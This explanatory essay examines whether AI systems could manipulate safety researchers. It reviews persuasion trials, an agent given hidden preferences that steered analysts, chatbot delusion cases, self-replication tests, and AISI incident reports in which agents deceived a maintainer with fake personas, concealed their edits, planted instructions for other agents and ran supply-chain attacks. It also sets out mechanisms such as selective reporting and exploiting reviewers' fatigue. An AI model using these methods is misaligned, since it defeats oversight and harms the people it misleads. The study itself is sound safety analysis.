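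Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase task, 13 per cent of those whose assistant had only a hidden incentive mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29 per cent of those whose assistant also had manipulation tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 8 and 10 per cent. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives, so more people may have been suspicious than said so. But if most noticed nothing, asking people whether an AI has influenced them would miss most cases.

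This trial found the largest effects, but it also had the lowest stakes because a bad choice had no consequences for participants. The products had no brand names and the situations were imaginary, so participants had little to go on except the descriptions and what the assistant said about them.

### What the experiments leave out

The participants in all three papers were members of the public, unlike those in a separate trial with professional analysts. They spent at most about an hour with a model in any one session, and usually much less, whereas gradual steering takes weeks or months. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found suggests that a single conversation is a poor way to change a researcher's mind for long, but she would talk with the model again the next morning. Suppose, for illustration, that each week of contact moves her by one point and that a tenth of the accumulated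 effect fades every week. The total then levels off at about ten points for as long as the contact continues. The real figure could be lower if repeated arguments become less convincing, or higher if trust grows. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

The participants also had no particular reason to expect manipulation. Sabour and colleagues presented their study as research into personalised help with decisions, and Akbulut and colleagues told the investment group that they were trying out a new platform. Someone whose job is to look for deception in a model starts out warier. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a finding that people are no less persuaded by a message when it is labelled as AI-written, but such a label is much weaker than a warning that the writer wants something from the reader. In the AI-box games, several gatekeepers gave in despite being forewarned,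 but these are anecdotes, and the persuaders were human.

Participants in these trials also did not have to break any rules. They could give up at most a small bonus, £3 in one British task, and often for a cause that people admire. A researcher who grants network access against company policy risks her job and, if she takes the warnings about AI seriously, much more. A gift of 21 pence does not show that a model could persuade her to do that knowingly. The trials are more relevant to requests that look routine, because she would not feel that she was breaking a rule.

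### Laboratory results and the wider world

Two recent articles accept that AI persuasion works in experiments but doubt that it is very effective outside them. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, places current systems between the median person and the median professional in persuasive ability. Linch's main reason is that AI persuasion seems much less common and much less effective in the world than it would be if these systems were as persuasive as professionals. Linch gives this general impression more weight than a limited number of contrived experiments, with moderate uncertainty. Linch also thinks the donation result is overstated because the sums were fractions of a pound.

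Linch and the experimenters disagree partly about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, swaying whole populations and inventing new ideologies. A model could beat every debater in fourteen-minute text chats and still be mediocre by that standard. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that AI has the narrower skill of persuading people in such chats, and they note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the human persuaders they tested.

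In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, gives a reason why strong results in experiments might have weak effects outside them. He argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Experimenters pay people for their attention. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 by traditional campaigning. The saving is real but limited, even though the conversation itself costs almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that paid surveys make long, attentive conversations much easier to obtain, and that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence.

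Experiments may also understate what the models can do, because ethics rules limit how far experimenters can let a model lie or exploit a real weakness. Linch describes an exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The model invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and its accounts did better than about 98 per cent of real users at changing people's minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that the same model wrote in the style of the forum, it reached only about the 78th percentile. The Zurich study was widely criticised, and Linch calls it unethical but finds it more realistic for that reason, since a system that meant harm would also lie. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the result is weak evidence about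 people who don't want to listen.

AI can sometimes change views that people already hold, too. In a 2024 experiment that Linch mentions, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Models have also become more persuasive. A 2025 analysis of seven earlier studies, also cited by Linch, found no significant difference in persuasiveness between models and people, whereas the newer systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more persuasive than experts. Published research tends to lag behind the latest models, which may be more persuasive still.

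A lack of visible influence could mean that models are not very persuasive, that few people have used them to persuade, or that their output rarely reaches an attentive audience. The last two explanations would reassure an election official much more than they would an AI developer. The developer pays its researchers to read the model's output closely all day, so the scarcity of attention that Simon describes does not protect them.

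### What the figures mean for a trained researcher

Existing views are hard to change, which protects a researcher better, but only on questions where she already has a view. An average change of 13 points out of 100 reverses a decision only if the person was already close to deciding the other way. A researcher who is sure that no model should have an account on the internal network would probably still refuse. But when an odd safety result appears and the model suggests that a bug in the testing software caused it, she may have no opinion yet. The experiments apply better to that kind of judgement than to a deliberate breach of policy. In the invented case, a series of such judgements made the later request look safe.

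Expertise may protect people from AI persuasion less than one would hope. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about a policy (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Researchers know far more about their field than even the better-informed participants knew about the policy, so expertise might protect them more. But the models in the other two trials did best on investments and purchases, where participants had to weigh figures and product details. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trust an AI too much when a question looks objective. If they are right, intuition would protect researchers poorly in technical work.

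A researcher can check a model's claims, which few paid participants have the time or reason to do, but this helps less when there are many claims. If a model made thirty-seven claims in about fourteen minutes and she needed two minutes to check each one against the logs, checking them all would take well over an hour. She would soon start checking only a sample, as the researcher in the invented case did. Errors or selective reporting in the unchecked claims would make the model little less persuasive, given how rarely participants noticed false claims.

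Her employer could make the model write less and answer more slowly. In the experiment, these limits removed the AI's lead over the debaters but left it about as persuasive as a coached champion. They would also take away much of the speed that makes the model useful for summarising logs. The limits would therefore make most sense on the few occasions when the model makes a request, such as for wider access, and people need to read only a short message with two or three checkable claims.

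## Gradual influence that experts do not notice

In the persuasion trials, participants knew which question was under discussion, and most talked with the model for only a few minutes. A researcher who works with a model for months rarely debates it. The model picks out facts, proposes methods and drafts conclusions, most of which she accepts because they are good. If this help were consistently biased in one direction, it could steer her decisions without changing what she would call her beliefs.

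### How ordinary help can steer a decision

A model that summarises test results has to leave most of them out, so anyone who reads only the summary draws conclusions from a selection. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested two AI systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, both systems ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome, and they also fabricated results. Shah said the problems took "a lot of sleuthing to track down". Rerunning an experiment can expose a fabricated number, but a reader shown only the best of ten real runs has to learn about the other nine to find out what is wrong.

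A model can also report correct numbers but describe them misleadingly. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a prompt to select findings that supported a hypothesis. The agent's estimates hardly changed, but its written conclusions almost always presented the evidence as supportive. A researcher who checked only the calculations would have found nothing wrong.

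Agents do not always oversell their results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes an analysis in which Claude explained that it had not led with its most statistically compelling result because picking the best of about 30 would overstate the evidence. The paper states that its findings do not establish that Claude models resist selecting results in this way. The user also learned about the 30 results only because Claude mentioned them.

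Defaults in an analysis can matter as much as the choice of what to report. Suppose a team will release a model only if it tries to open a forbidden file in fewer than 2 per cent of test runs. The model tries in 12 of 400 runs, or 3 per cent, but 8 of those attempts happened in 100 runs that crashed. Without the crashed runs, the rate is 4 in 300, or 1.3 per cent. The team could defend leaving them out, since an unfinished run is a poor test, or keeping them in, since the attempt may have caused the crash. If the model writes the analysis code and drops crashed runs by default, the team may release it without discussing whether those runs should count.

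An agent's starting beliefs can influence such choices. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents with opposing assigned beliefs analysed the same data, on questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology. They often reached opposite conclusions, and after exploring the data they tended to pick final analyses that matched their assigned beliefs. A review for mistakes might not reveal this, because a methodologically sound analysis can still be the one that favours the agent's belief. In *Inference after coding agents*, two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5 per cent of one group of agents' analyses to be methodologically sound.

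People are less inclined to look for such choices when a model agrees with them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes an experiment that used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to compare five models with and without information about the user. The models often agreed more when they had this information. Short user profiles caused the largest increases in three models, although one model showed no significant change. A researcher who uses one model for months gives it a lot of this information.

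Agreement is also easy to mistake for accuracy. If a researcher is right about nine technical questions in ten, a model that always agreed with her would also be right nine times in ten, and would seem dependable. Its errors would all be on the questions she got wrong, where she needs it to disagree.

Small commitments can then lead to larger ones, but this foot-in-the-door effect is weak on average, and in one pooled analysis nearly half of the individual studies found no effect or the reverse. A related method, the low-ball technique, fits technical work better. The persuader gets someone to agree to a request and then makes the terms worse. Burger and Caputo's 2015 analysis of many experiments found a similarly small correlation with compliance (0.16). The technique works mainly when the commitment is public, the same person makes both requests, and the terms change only modestly.

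A shared project can meet all of these conditions. Colleagues know that the researcher approved the model's account, the same model requests more access, and each increase is small, such as from reading one folder to reading two. Once a dozen test scripts depend on the account, closing it would also take her a week of work, which is a practical reason to continue that these experiments don't measure.

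The last mechanism is growing dependence on the system's own summaries. Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic studied its own staff and estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their AI agents produce in a day. The agents' combined working hours passed those of the staff in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. The outlet also cites a Drexel University professor, who says a system may work reliably for months, and people then learn that checking rarely changes the result.

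That lesson is hard to resist because it is often correct. If one summary in 200 contains a serious error and each check takes ten minutes, a researcher spends about 33 hours for every error she finds, and most managers would tell her to stop. But this calculation assumes that errors are accidental and spread evenly over the work. A model with a hidden aim would need to mislead her only once, on an important point.

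Dependence on a model can also reduce contact with other people. Inc. Russia reported that in an earlier Anthropic survey of 132 of its engineers and scientists, respondents said they now went to Claude first with questions they once asked colleagues. Deseret News (2025) quotes a senior engineer from the survey who said that junior staff "don't come to me with questions as often". The engineer also thought the AI gave faster and better answers. Even so, each question that goes to the model gives colleagues one fewer chance to point out that something looks wrong.

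In a 2024 *Nature* article, Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett called this general danger "illusions of understanding", in which scientists who rely on AI believe they understand more than they do (*Doing more but learning less*, 2024). Skill does not reliably protect people. The Transmitter describes a test in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the tool.

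### The Anthropic trial

These mechanisms are plausible, but most of the evidence for them comes from AI agents working alone or from people doing other kinds of work. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial that measured how far an agent's preferences shape an expert's work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with Claude Code. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), starts from the usual assumption that the agent does the work while the expert makes the important decisions.

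Each analyst worked for about an hour with a version of Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to extend or end it. The task involved four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and instructions hidden from the analyst told the agent to argue for it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the instructions also told the agent to stay honest, not to distort the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

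The options below come from the study's diagram, as reproduced in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026). The percentages are the shares of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured, as reported in Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

| Decision | Options | Followed the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
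| Weighting | By production, or equally for each farm | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences in level, or comparing changes over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

Such choices can reverse a conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that the programme raises output by 8 per cent on ten large farms that grow half the cooperative's crops, and has no effect on the other ninety. The average gain is 4 per cent if the analyst weights farms by production, but 0.8 per cent if every farm counts equally. The analysts' threshold for extending the programme was about 3 to 4 per cent, so the weighting alone could decide the recommendation.

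Overall, the analysts sided with the agent in 86 per cent of the decisions about method. Because a coin had chosen the agent's side, they would have agreed with it about half the time if it had no influence. This means an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent preferred it than when the agent preferred the alternative.

Many of the analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. In 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency for the first suggestion in a discussion to pull later judgements towards it.

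But the agent could also change views that people had already stated. Analysts who had taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, but only 6 per cent of the time when it agreed. This comparison covers only a minority of the decisions, since the agent usually spoke first, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

### What the analysts said afterwards

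After the task, most of the analysts remembered their decisions accurately. When the team asked them to justify them, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. On a final questionnaire, 52 per cent called the recommendation more their own than the agent's, though the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more credit. Nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences, and the analysts who had followed it every time were as confident in their recommendations as the rest.

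The 15 per cent figure does not prove that the others were unaware of the agent's influence. People who have to justify a statistical method normally give the reason for using it, and a good reason is just as good if it came from a colleague or a machine. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent. More of them might have named the agent if the team had asked who suggested the method.

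People can misjudge what influenced them even when asked about it directly. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The listed price swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students', even though the agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

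### A weaker effect on the recommendation

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but it had less influence there. When it favoured extending the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured ending the programme. In the main analysis, which adjusted for some characteristics of the analysts, the effect was 17 percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). It was significant in a simpler analysis without the adjustments (p = 0.037). Both tests looked for an effect in only one direction, as TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes, so the usual two-directional test would make the evidence look weaker. The team also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend something their own estimate contradicted. The estimated effect was 23 points, but this too could be chance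 (p = 0.110).

One explanation is that, by then, the analysts had a number and a threshold to compare it with. This is encouraging because it suggests that a rule fixed in advance limits what an agent can achieve by arguing for a conclusion. But the number depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences that the coin had assigned for those decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The 82 per cent figure is rough because there were at most 50 people to analyse, but it suggests that an agent could influence a conclusion by determining the steps that lead to it.

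A separate coin flip set each of the agent's preferences in the trial, so they often favoured different results. A model steering analysts towards a particular result would favour whichever four options produced it. If an analyst's four decisions are independent, the chance of following the agent on all of them is 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81, or about 55 per cent. An agent without influence would get all four of its preferred options about 6 per cent of the time (one in sixteen).

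The assumption of independence is probably false. An analyst who trusts the agent on one decision is likely to trust it on the next, which would make complete agreement more common. However the decisions are related, the four percentages imply that between 45 and 81 per cent of the analysts followed the agent every time. The figure would be 45 per cent only if no analyst rejected the agent's advice more than once.

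### How far the trial applies to AI researchers

The trial involved one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had two years or less of professional analysis experience. An AI researcher who has tested models for years would have firmer views about how to test them. The team deliberately gave the agent strong preferences, so an ordinary agent might have less influence.

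The team registered its analysis plan after 17 of the participants had started. Researchers register such plans to show that they did not choose the analysis after seeing the results. The delay modestly weakens the evidence for the main finding, since a 72-point effect would survive most reasonable changes of method, but it is a more serious problem for a borderline result like the effect on the recommendation.

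The trial also lacked a comparable group without AI. Another 11 analysts worked without an agent, but they had chosen to do so and had less experience on average, as Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* explains. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent, and six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50. These differences do not show that the agent prevented errors. The trial can still show how much the agent's preference mattered, because that preference was assigned at random, but it cannot show what the 50 would have decided on their own.

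Even when the team assigned the agent no preferences, it was not neutral and chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Many analysts would therefore get the same advice in ordinary use.

TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's autonomy. This is fair, because both options were defensible, and an analyst who accepted the agent's choice and spent the time on something else may have made a good decision. But the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is bad. The article also describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When an AI offered deliberately wrong answers, people admitted ignorance much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without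 the AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying them for correct answers and penalising mistakes helped only a little.

Turner concludes that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered. He suggests instructing the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently, which the agent in the trial rarely did. Such an instruction should work well against an ordinary bias, but less well against a model with a hidden aim, because that model could describe the alternative badly.

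### Cases outside the laboratory

Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who decided that LaMDA was sentient, is the best-known example of someone whose views changed while testing a model. He began the tests in autumn 2021, and Nitasha Tiku described his case in the *Washington Post* in June 2022. When he and LaMDA talked about religion, he noticed that it talked about its rights and personhood, and it changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He told Tiku that he had concluded, as a priest, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it.

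Lemoine also acted on his belief. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to a representative of a US congressional committee about Google's conduct, and published his conversations with the model. Google said he had broken its confidentiality rules and dismissed him that July. So a tester broke his employer's rules on behalf of the system he was testing, much as the argument about AI manipulation predicts. But he did it openly, and the disclosures gave LaMDA no access to anything. Google also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. Lemoine's reaction could therefore be due to something unusual about him rather than to an unusually persuasive model.

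A LessWrong user called blaked described a faster change in *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI* (2023). Blaked already considered AGI the greatest danger to humanity and began with a low opinion of chatbots. After several days of talking to a chatbot persona, blaked had fallen in love with it and was discussing the ethics of its confinement with it. Blaked thought they might have been unable to resist letting it out if it had been a real AGI. This is one person's account of an episode they had sought out, and nobody tested what they would have done. But it does show that someone who worries about AI can still become attached to one.

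In other cases, people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported one in the *New York Times* in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary form of mathematics. He asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether this was real, and it reassured him. He warned security officials about what his discovery could do. The delusion began to break when he asked another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that the discovery was very unlikely to be real.

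Brooks tried to check his beliefs, but he kept asking the system that had encouraged them. A researcher who asks a model whether its own summary is complete makes a milder version of the same mistake. Otherwise their situations are quite different, because Brooks was working alone, outside his field, on a question that no colleague was waiting to review.

Cases like these attract attention because they are extreme, so they are a poor guide to how often such things happen. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is a large number of people, but it includes people who were already ill, and the estimate does not show that the chatbot caused these signs.

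*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, is the largest study of the problem in real conversations. The researchers used an automated method to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion, which suggests that they would rarely complain. The researchers measured the potential for distortion and mostly could not see what users did next. Their method would also tend to miss slow influence spread over hundreds of conversations, none of them alarming by itself.

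### Intentions, beliefs and actions

There is no good evidence that a model intended the change in any of these cases. ChatGPT, for example, had no apparent goal that a recruiter's mathematics would serve. A simpler explanation is that models learn to continue a conversation in a way that suits the user. Some of the replies could still count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which concerns likely effects. The cause affects what a developer should do next. Changing the training may help if training for approval made the model flatter people, but if the model is pursuing an aim of its own, the new training might teach it to be less obvious.

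The Anthropic trial is harder to classify, because the agent concealed its assigned goal. Its arguments were honest and it said nothing false about the data, so it seems to have used rational persuasion under a definition that considers only the arguments. It did not meet the stricter definition, which requires transparent goals. The hidden assignment was relevant because an analyst who learned that a coin flip had decided which option the agent argued for would probably have given its advice less weight and asked about the other option.

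A change of mind is weak evidence of manipulation by itself. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) challenges the assumption that scientists' evaluations of research ideas stay fixed. If people's ratings of the same ideas drift anyway, a researcher who becomes less worried about a model over three months may have been manipulated, may have learned something, or may just have changed her mind. The invented researcher had a good reason to trust the model more after a month of accurate summaries, but she mistakenly extended that trust to a subject on which she had not checked the model.

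People can also act harmfully without any change in their beliefs, and a large change in beliefs may not lead to a harmful act. Brooks's beliefs changed enormously, but the people he warned could ignore him. In the example of the 400 test runs, the team members might hold the same views about AI as when they started, feel no attachment to the model and still release it because of a default that nobody discussed. A test of their attitudes would find nothing unusual, and only someone who examined the decision would notice the missing crashes.

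## What spreading across networks could mean

If the team in that example released its model, everyone who used it would be exposed to any problems the missing crashes concealed. The argument about manipulation depends on some route like this from one person's mistake to widespread harm. The phrase "spreading across networks" can refer to four such routes. Copies of the system could run on other machines after someone grants it access. A persuaded researcher could pass a belief to her colleagues. One AI agent could influence other agents. Or a single model could push many people in the same direction at once.

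### Copies on other machines

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. To run a copy elsewhere, a system would have to reach the weights, obtain a powerful enough computer, install everything on it and keep it running. A manipulated researcher could help by approving an account that can read the weights or rent computers in the company's name. The harm could then extend beyond her mistake, because someone would have to find and disable every copy to stop it.

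The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills a model would need to spread, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing time. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 tests, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on the same 11 by summer 2025. The models were better at obtaining money and computers than at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. AISI ran these tests in controlled settings, thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of any model trying to copy itself spontaneously. AISI explains that a model probably can't replicate by itself unless it can do all the tasks, and even then it might fail at the whole sequence.

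In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into another computer and set up a working language model on it. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, Opus 4.5 in 16 per cent and Opus 4.6 in 81 per cent. All three came out within nine months. The Claude models couldn't access their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, a model that anyone can download. A small version of Qwen copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts. In one demonstration, it spread through three more computers in under three hours without human help.

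Every target had one deliberately easy flaw and no defences, so these rates are weak evidence about a well-run company network. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* reports similar findings from Anthropic researchers, that small models can do many of the steps and stronger ones completed the sequence in simplified tests. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", because the two studies it examined pointed in opposite directions. The review covered systems available up to mid-2025, before the jump to 81 per cent.

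Most of this research tests whether a model can copy itself to other machines without human help, but a model that persuaded a researcher to give it access wouldn't need to break in. Air and colleagues describe an earlier experiment closer to that case, in which an older Qwen model was given direct access to the second machine and copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts. For a small model, then, most of the difficulty may be gaining access. A company's newest model would also need much more hardware, and the company would presumably guard its weights more closely than a test network is guarded.

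### Beliefs passing between colleagues

The main defence in *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* is to let only staff without access rights talk to a new model. This fails if those staff can pass the model's influence on to others, so the post assumes that they don't acquire its power to persuade. It allows one exception, for information that a person would feel strongly compelled to share. It also proposes removing staff within 24 hours if they try to get colleagues to talk to the model, a rule that would matter less if influence always stopped with the first person.

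The best evidence on the question comes from online groups that formed around chatbot personas. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the forum writer Adele Lopez describes reading hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. From April 2025, many ChatGPT users reported that they had "awakened" a conscious being in the chatbot. Some then posted manifestos on its behalf, founded forums and shared short prompts, called seeds, meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few seeds, and they worked about half the time. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, about 30 per cent of cases led to some such project.

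These users often passed on just a prompt. The newcomer then talked with their own chatbot, which did the persuading. So the assumption could be true and still fail to protect a company. A swayed researcher wouldn't need the model's persuasive skill if she could get a colleague to ask the model a question, and in many AI companies the colleague is already using it. *Persona Parasitology* develops a similar idea, treating the thing that spreads as a pattern of information that both people and models carry. It predicts that distinct variants will emerge for different routes, such as public forums and long private conversations, and says that uniformity in late 2026 would count against the idea.

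Lopez's cases are a poor sample of AI researchers. The strongest predictors were heavy drug use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism, although the cases also included successful developers. Moderators of ordinary forums soon shut the posts down. Some users may also have spread the personas out of sympathy for a being they thought was conscious, rather than because they had lost their judgement. An engineering team would probably reject a mystical manifesto, but it would be much more likely to accept a claim like "The model's summaries are reliable", which sounds reasonable and comes from a colleague who tested the model and whom the team has no reason to doubt.

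Colleagues could correct a researcher the model has manipulated, but only if she listens to them rather than to the model. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who showed a chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims about sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that discovering something others wanted to suppress had put them in danger. A researcher who pastes a colleague's objection into the model and asks for a reply gives the model a similar chance to explain it away, though the result would presumably be less extreme.

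### Agents influencing other agents

AI agents can also influence one another without copying any weights, but only if one agent reads what another has written and treats it as a fact or an instruction. A researcher swayed by a model could make this possible by letting the model write to a document that other agents use. Suppose the model adds a line to a shared guide saying that safety analyses should leave out crashed runs. Every agent that follows the guide would then leave them out, and the model would not have to persuade anyone else.

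AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes something like this happening during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created. Later agents found and used them. Because all the agents had been given the same task, the messages did not have to change any agent's goal, but they did carry help between runs that were supposed to be independent. The agent also tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to pick them up.

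CivAI describes users in the persona groups who reply to one another with text copied from their chatbots, so that two AIs hold a conversation through them. One of these users wrote, "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

### One model and many people

A model that shows the same bias in every conversation can influence many people who never talk to each other, even if it has no network account. A single researcher could help this influence spread by overlooking the bias or calling it harmless when her company decides whether to release the model.

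There is decent evidence that people who use the same model can be affected in similar ways. Lopez traced the vast majority of the persona cases to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and suspected that an update on 27 March 2025 had caused the sudden rise in April. Changing the model can also change its behavior toward all users at once. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model plays a user in 20-turn conversations with the chatbot under test, starting from 30 prompts on subjects such as conspiracy theories and AI consciousness. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, escalated less and disagreed with the user more.

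Known cases of serious harm are few compared with the number of users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, which collects such reports. This count can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because people who weren't harmed have no reason to report anything, and some who were harmed may never have heard of the project.

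A chatbot can be widely used without having wide influence. AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and estimated that 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. Yet in its experiments, chatbots and ordinary internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost exactly the same amount. Because those chatbots were not trying to mislead anyone, the result is reassuring about normal use but much less so about a model with an unnoticed bias.

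The same problem can arise inside a company. Suppose 25 researchers each estimate the chance that a model would misuse network access, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points in either direction. If their errors are independent, the average will typically be wrong by only 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 25). But if the model has also reassured all of them, lowering every estimate by 5 points, averaging won't remove that shift. Asking another 25 people who use the model wouldn't help, and comparing the researchers with one another wouldn't reveal the shift.

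### An agent that tried to persuade a gatekeeper

In the July test, an AI system also tried to persuade a human gatekeeper. AISI had given agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the agents' full abilities. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

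In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

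Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it was trying to complete its task, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led it to believe that there was no permitted solution. AISI couldn't be sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that when AISI later gave Mythos 5 summaries stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, the model kept attacking at the same rate. That makes it harder to believe that an innocent misunderstanding fully explains its behavior.

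The refusal is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the maintainer was in a fairly good position to refuse. The maintainer was dealing with strangers, could inspect the code, and was involved for four days at most. The hypothetical researcher has months of good experience with the model and can't inspect what it will do with an account. But she knows her colleagues by sight, so it would be much harder to fool her with a crowd of fake supporters. AISI thought the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases and had depended on people being vigilant.

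A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, behaved similarly in simulations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews and completed an attack of this general kind in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The targets were simulated, so these figures don't measure how often real people would give in. The model often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. A busy researcher who answers requests that way could let a model go ahead without being persuaded of anything.

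### Whether an AI needs to persuade anyone

In 2026, AI agents under test got into several outside organisations' systems by technical means, which strengthened the objection that a capable system has easier options than persuasion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which two OpenAI models took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. A system that can do that has little reason to spend three months earning a researcher's trust in order to copy itself.

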